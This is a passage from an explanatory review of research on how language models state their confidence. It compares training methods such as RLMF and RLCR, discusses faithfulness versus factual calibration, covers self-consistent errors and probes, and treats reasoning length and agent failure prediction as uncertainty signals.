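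Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by "up to 63%". The standard training used the same rewards and training questions, without the multiplication by 1 + Z. The 63% comes from Qwen3-8B alone, whose score fell to 0.51 after standard training. After that training, the model often produced nonsense following an unfinished tag, so the 63% mostly reflects a failed baseline. For the other three models, RLMF improved on standard training by about 9%.

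Even the 9% may not come entirely from the model's predictions about itself. The multiplier is never below 1, so it gives extra weight to every reply of above-average faithfulness. The ablations compare several formulas for Z but not a fixed multiplier, which would have separated the two effects. The choice of training questions also helped. Liu and colleagues had each model rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then trained on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. RLMF brought Qwen3-8B to 0.83 with these questions and 0.76 with randomly chosen ones.

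Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, with the measured intrinsic confidence written after every sentence. They then used only one task, PopQA, for reinforcement learning, so the results on the other nine don't by themselves show that the skill transferred. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averaged only about 0.69, though Llama's average fell by just a few hundredths.

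Three graduate students compared rewritten RLMF answers with FUT answers on 120 examples. They preferred the RLMF answers for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context in 95% to 98% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that people prefer varied hedges to FUT's fixed openings. The students did not judge whether the hedges matched the model's confidence or helped anyone decide which answers to trust.

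### Where to put the signal in a long answer

A long answer needs more than one confidence score, so RLMF scores each sentence, following an earlier method called LoVeC. Zhang and colleagues introduced LoVeC in *Reinforcement Learning for Better Verbalized Confidence in Long-Form Generation* (2025). It also trains a model to state a confidence for each sentence, but aims for the stated confidence to match the facts rather than the model's own confidence. Scoring whole sentences is less precise than scoring separate claims, but it takes less computation.

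A confidence score written after a sentence cannot change that sentence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared two designs in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. In one, the model states its confidence after the answer, and in the other, it writes a marker during its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. Both designs train the model's expressed uncertainty to track correctness rather than its intrinsic confidence.

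The researchers used the RLCR reward to train the model to state its confidence after each answer. Before training, Llama 3 8B stated more than 50% confidence in 90% of its wrong answers on five sets of factual questions. After training, it did so for 3.5%.

For the marker, they used these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the model's expected score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker therefore raises the expected score when p is below about 57%. Guo and colleagues also subtract points for using it more than twice, so the model can't gain by using it everywhere.

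After training, about 82% of wrong replies contained the marker, up from 46% before training with the same instruction. But the marker also appeared in about 36% of right replies, and in 95% of all replies on the hardest question set. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, partly because the model learned to finish with an answer, whereas 41% of its replies before training had no final answer line.

Either signal can prompt a program to search for documents and have the model answer again. Guo and colleagues tested this on 2,500 questions:

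| Method | Exactly right | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN, the best earlier method tested | 32.7% | 77% |
| Confidence after the answer | 41.6% | 48% |
| Marker during reasoning | 40.9% | 61% |

The late signal did slightly better with fewer searches, so signalling earlier brought no clear benefit here. Better decisions about when to search are unlikely to explain all of the improvement over the other methods. On one question set, the model that stated its confidence got 52.4% exactly right while searching on only 25% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for the untrained model without searching. For searching alone to explain that gap, nearly every search would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Training probably also improved the answers or made them match the answer key more closely. A signal during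 reasoning may be more useful in long tasks, where one bad step can spoil the rest, but Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions.

### Agreement with the facts or with the model

Researchers disagree about which target developers should put first. Liu and colleagues weight faithfulness twelve times as heavily as calibration against the facts. With those weights, the best confidence to state is (12g + p)/13, which is close to g. The table applies this formula to three invented cases.

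| Case | Intrinsic confidence g | Chance of being right p | Combined reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconception | 95% | 20% | 89% |
| Long calculation | 40% | 95% | 44% |
| Well-known fact | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the first case, a faithful model misleads its users, and in the second it leads them to doubt a good answer. Both cases occur in practice. Preference training can make samples agree more often than the model's knowledge justifies. Nakkiran and colleagues, on the other hand, found base models whose most common answer to a mathematics problem was nearly always right even though many samples differed. The targets conflict only when intrinsic confidence is a poor guide to the facts.

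The case for faithfulness is that a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy without showing whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Yona and colleagues argue that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should not assert one and leave out the other. Measuring faithfulness also requires no answer key, so developers can in principle train for it on questions nobody has answered.

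There is weak evidence that methods designed for factual calibration reduce faithfulness. In the *MetaFaith* experiments, one such method, SAR, cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13. SAR is a way of calculating uncertainty, so the drop may reflect a changed estimate more than changed wording. If the intrinsic confidences of single-claim answers covered the whole range, even the worst wording would score 0.25, so a score of 0.13 would be impossible. Another method, FaR, which changes the prompt, also lowered scores sharply, while simple rescaling of the probabilities often raised them.

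Liu and colleagues report that RLMF preserves factual calibration, but their Brier score uses the model's intrinsic confidence, not the confidence it states. After RLMF, Llama answered 41% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better). Always stating 41% would have scored 0.24. Even if Llama reported its intrinsic confidence perfectly, users would therefore get slightly worse forecasts than if it stated 41% for every answer.

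Liu and colleagues accept that the two targets involve a trade-off and say the choice between them depends on the application. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs confidence that agrees with the facts. Faithful wording is more useful to a developer checking whether a model reports its own state accurately, or to a user deciding whether to ask again.

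## What a model learns when it is trained to state its confidence

A model whose stated confidence improves may have learned to recognise its own mistakes, or it may have learned to report how consistently it gives the same answer. These produce nearly the same results as long as consistent answers are usually right. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time and is reporting consistency, it will state high confidence in that answer.

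### Accuracy and consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what the predictions followed. They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. The researchers could therefore read the probability of each option directly, and they computed two numbers from these probabilities:

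- *Accuracy* is the probability that the model gives to the right option.
- *Output consistency* is 1 − H / ln M, where M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of their probabilities. It is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. It is a measure of intrinsic confidence, so it ignores which option is true.

Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened and the options are 1859, 1869, 1879 and 1889.

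| | 1869 (right) | 1859 | Each other year | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the date | 94% | 2% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Model has no idea | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model is consistently wrong | 2% | 94% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Confidence would be high in the first row and close to zero in the last if it tracks accuracy, but the same in both if it tracks consistency.

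A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing these two cases. Suppose four in five of its settled answers in training are like the first row and the rest are like the last. If the model can't tell which are which, it minimizes its average squared error by stating a confidence of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 76%, every time. That would be calibrated for this group of questions, but it would not flag any of the consistent errors. On a new topic where only half of the settled answers are like the first row, 48% would be right, and the same 76% would be 28 percentage points too high.

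### What the trained models tracked

Yax and colleagues had models give their confidence before answering, so the models had to judge whether they knew the answer without having written one to check. They added a small set of trainable parameters, called adapters, to each model, along with a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the adapters and the probe to make that number match the original model's accuracy. They kept whole topics out of training, such as ophthalmology and physiology in the medical set.

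On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 before training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from the probe and the second from percentages that the untrained models wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had already found that base models' internal probabilities contained information missing from their stated percentages, so part of the increase may come from measuring confidence differently.

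After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on held-out medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right on questions where it nearly always chose the correct option, but far too high on many where it reliably chose a wrong one. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

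On arithmetic, the pattern reversed. The model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so it was low even on problems that the model consistently got wrong. But the held-out arithmetic was much closer to the training questions. It consisted of multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training set contained harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers.

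To check whether this closeness explained the result, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every set of questions. The table shows confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All sets | −0.13 |

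When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic and their consistency on other tasks. Among individual test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy.

The models also learned to track consistency first. The correlation between consistency and confidence peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On academic and medical questions, the models later learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

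A probe at the end of the network might pick up consistency only because the model computes its answer probabilities there, so Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on academic and medical questions, by about the same margin as before. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference nearly disappeared. Information about how consistent the model's answers will be therefore seems to exist in the network well before the model produces an answer.

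Yax and colleagues liken consistency tracking to looking inward and accuracy tracking to what an observer learns by watching someone's results. The comparison fits the data, but the correlations do not prove that the probe reads the model's own answer probabilities. Hard questions tend to produce scattered answers, so a probe that detected only a question's apparent difficulty would also track consistency to some extent. The adapters were trained on 108,000 sums and may also have learned enough arithmetic to identify the right option, but the experiment did not test this.

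The experiment also differs from RLCR because the adapters only predicted accuracy, and a model with them attached could no longer answer questions. Larger models, written reasoning or free-form answers might give different results. Still, consistency tracking would help explain why RLCR's confidences on unfamiliar datasets moved in the right direction but not far enough. It would also mean that a reward based on the facts can end up teaching something closer to faithful calibration.

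### Can a model detect its consistent errors at all?

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect some of its own confident errors, since it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error *self-consistent* if a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all matched it. As models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

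The researchers then compared ways of separating right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Method | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on a different question set | 0.91 | 0.73 |
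| Same-set probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Agreement between samples cannot detect self-consistent errors, by definition, and it scores slightly below chance here because some right answers vary a little between samples. The trained probes did much better than chance, so the model's activations contain some information about these errors. The drop in performance when the question set changes fits the finding that accuracy tracking is mostly local.

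A second model helps because models tend to make different errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Written reasoning may make consistency a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping each model's parameters the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so agreement remained a good signal overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 on those problems compared with 0.95 without reasoning.

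### Judging the question and judging the answer

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, they trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families to predict whether a proposed answer to a question was right. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat methods that rely on prompting. The trained models did about as well on social science, which was almost absent from their training data, as on other subjects. Training on multiple-choice questions also helped with free-form ones, though less than training on free-form questions helped with multiple-choice ones. The models also gave lower confidence to questions that had no answer.

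To find out what the models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades in the training data but replaced the answers with wrong ones. For example, a grade of "correct" on the Suez question might now appear beside the answer "1859". A model trained on this data could learn only which questions it tended to get wrong. It still performed surprisingly well, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. So training on the real answers had taught models to recognize risky questions and, to some extent, to judge the answer itself.

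Kapoor and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B, once trained, predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. Mistral has no access to Llama's activations, so it must have relied on the question, the answer and its own knowledge. So better confidence estimates alone are not evidence of self-knowledge.

These results conflict less with those of Yax and colleagues than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues measured transfer with ECE and AUROC over all answers, and a model whose confidence tracks the consistency of its answers can score well on both if it rarely repeats the same wrong answer. They also gave their models the answer to be judged, while Yax and colleagues had theirs predict before answering.

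### Signals of knowing inside a model

Models also have internal signals that affect whether they answer at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied these signals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model made up the answer "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

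The chat format seems to switch on a group of "can't answer" features by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so the model readily names Michael Jordan's sport. The unfamiliar name Batkin activated none of these suppressing features, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers switched on the suppressing features artificially, the model named an apparently random sport.

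This signal can respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

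The evidence comes from a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually strong interventions to get these effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Still, the examples suggest that fine-tuning connected a familiarity signal to the decision to abstain, and that this mechanism can fail to prevent errors about well-known subjects.

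### The length of the reasoning

The amount a reasoning model writes before answering can also indicate its uncertainty. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5 on ten question sets. Answers with longer reasoning were wrong more often, and on average length separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did. Adding the two signals together gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons, so each contained information the other lacked.

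In another experiment, Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. The average AUROC of reasoning length rose from 0.56 to 0.59, while that of stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.56. The changes are small, but they suggest that training can make a model's behaviour a better guide to its uncertainty while making its stated confidence less informative.

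Length helped predict errors even among questions of similar difficulty, so the need for more steps on harder questions does not fully explain the link. Devic and colleagues attribute much of this predictive value to words such as "maybe" and "wait", which mark points where the model could easily have continued differently. For one model, counting the most informative of these words in each set of questions worked almost as well as measuring length.

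*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* disputes both the origin of this signal and the role of the words. On open-ended mathematics, length was just as informative in models that were not reasoning, and most informative in Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. Counting hedges in Qwen3-8B's replies gave an AUROC of 0.81, but 0.47 with the effect of length removed. Length also lost accuracy in all eight models when tested on a different question set from the one used to fit it, usually more than any other signal tested.

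The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median length was 1.33 to 4.79 times as great for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the test, but that the two sets of lengths overlapped substantially.

### Transfer to new kinds of task

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned two models either to state their confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one skill did not reliably improve the other, although both depend on the same knowledge. If training had given the models general access to their own certainty, both skills should have improved. Training on several tasks together brought broader gains.

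Because agents take many steps to complete a task, researchers can distinguish between a model knowing that a task is hard and noticing that an attempt is going wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B do household chores in a text simulation and state at every step how likely it was to succeed in the end. The reward was based on the Brier score, which compared the model's stated confidence with the final outcome. Training lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate.

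The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail, although a second simulation showed some early sign of this ability. This resembles the observer's knowledge that Yax and colleagues describe, because the agent had learned which tasks it usually fails.

A model's confidence can also appear to predict success only because it tracks progress through the task. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success as well as or better than the trained model's confidence in two of three simulations. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's was near 0.5.

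Without such training, models do not reliably get better at judging whether they will succeed as they see more of a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their confidence as they worked through software problems. Most OpenAI models became modestly better at telling success from failure, while Claude models became worse at it and increasingly overconfident.

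### How people find their confident errors

People seem to have the same difficulty. Someone who firmly believes that the canal opened in 1859 feels no doubt, so they have none to report. Yax and colleagues cite a study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in perceptual judgements followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy. Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose stated confidence better matched whether they would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right.

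Other people point out a person's confident errors one at a time and may remember them. A reward such as RLCR's scores every answer, but only on the training questions. People are corrected on the subjects they keep talking about, whereas a model's training usually ends before its users ask their questions. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy only on questions similar to the training data, its confidence will be unreliable when users ask about something sufficiently different.

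To replace those other people, a training set would have to contain many self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers the model gives every time it is asked the same question. Developers could find them by sampling the model's answer to each question repeatedly. They would then need to pair each error with an equally consistent right answer on the same topic. Otherwise the model could predict the grade from the topic or from its own consistency, without learning anything else.

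The errors would also have to cover the range of subjects and tasks people bring to the model. Developers would have to repeat the search as the model changed, because training that corrects some errors may introduce others. The grades must come from outside the model. A second model could flag many of the errors, because two models rarely share the same ones, but catching misconceptions common to both would require a reliable reference or a human expert.

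*Too Consistent to Detect* gives an idea of how well this might work, because it trained probes on equal numbers of self-consistent errors and right answers. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on the question set they were trained on and 0.69 to 0.79 on another. To show that a model had learned to detect its errors in general, developers would have to test it on self-consistent errors from topics it wasn't trained on, and report those results separately from its average calibration.
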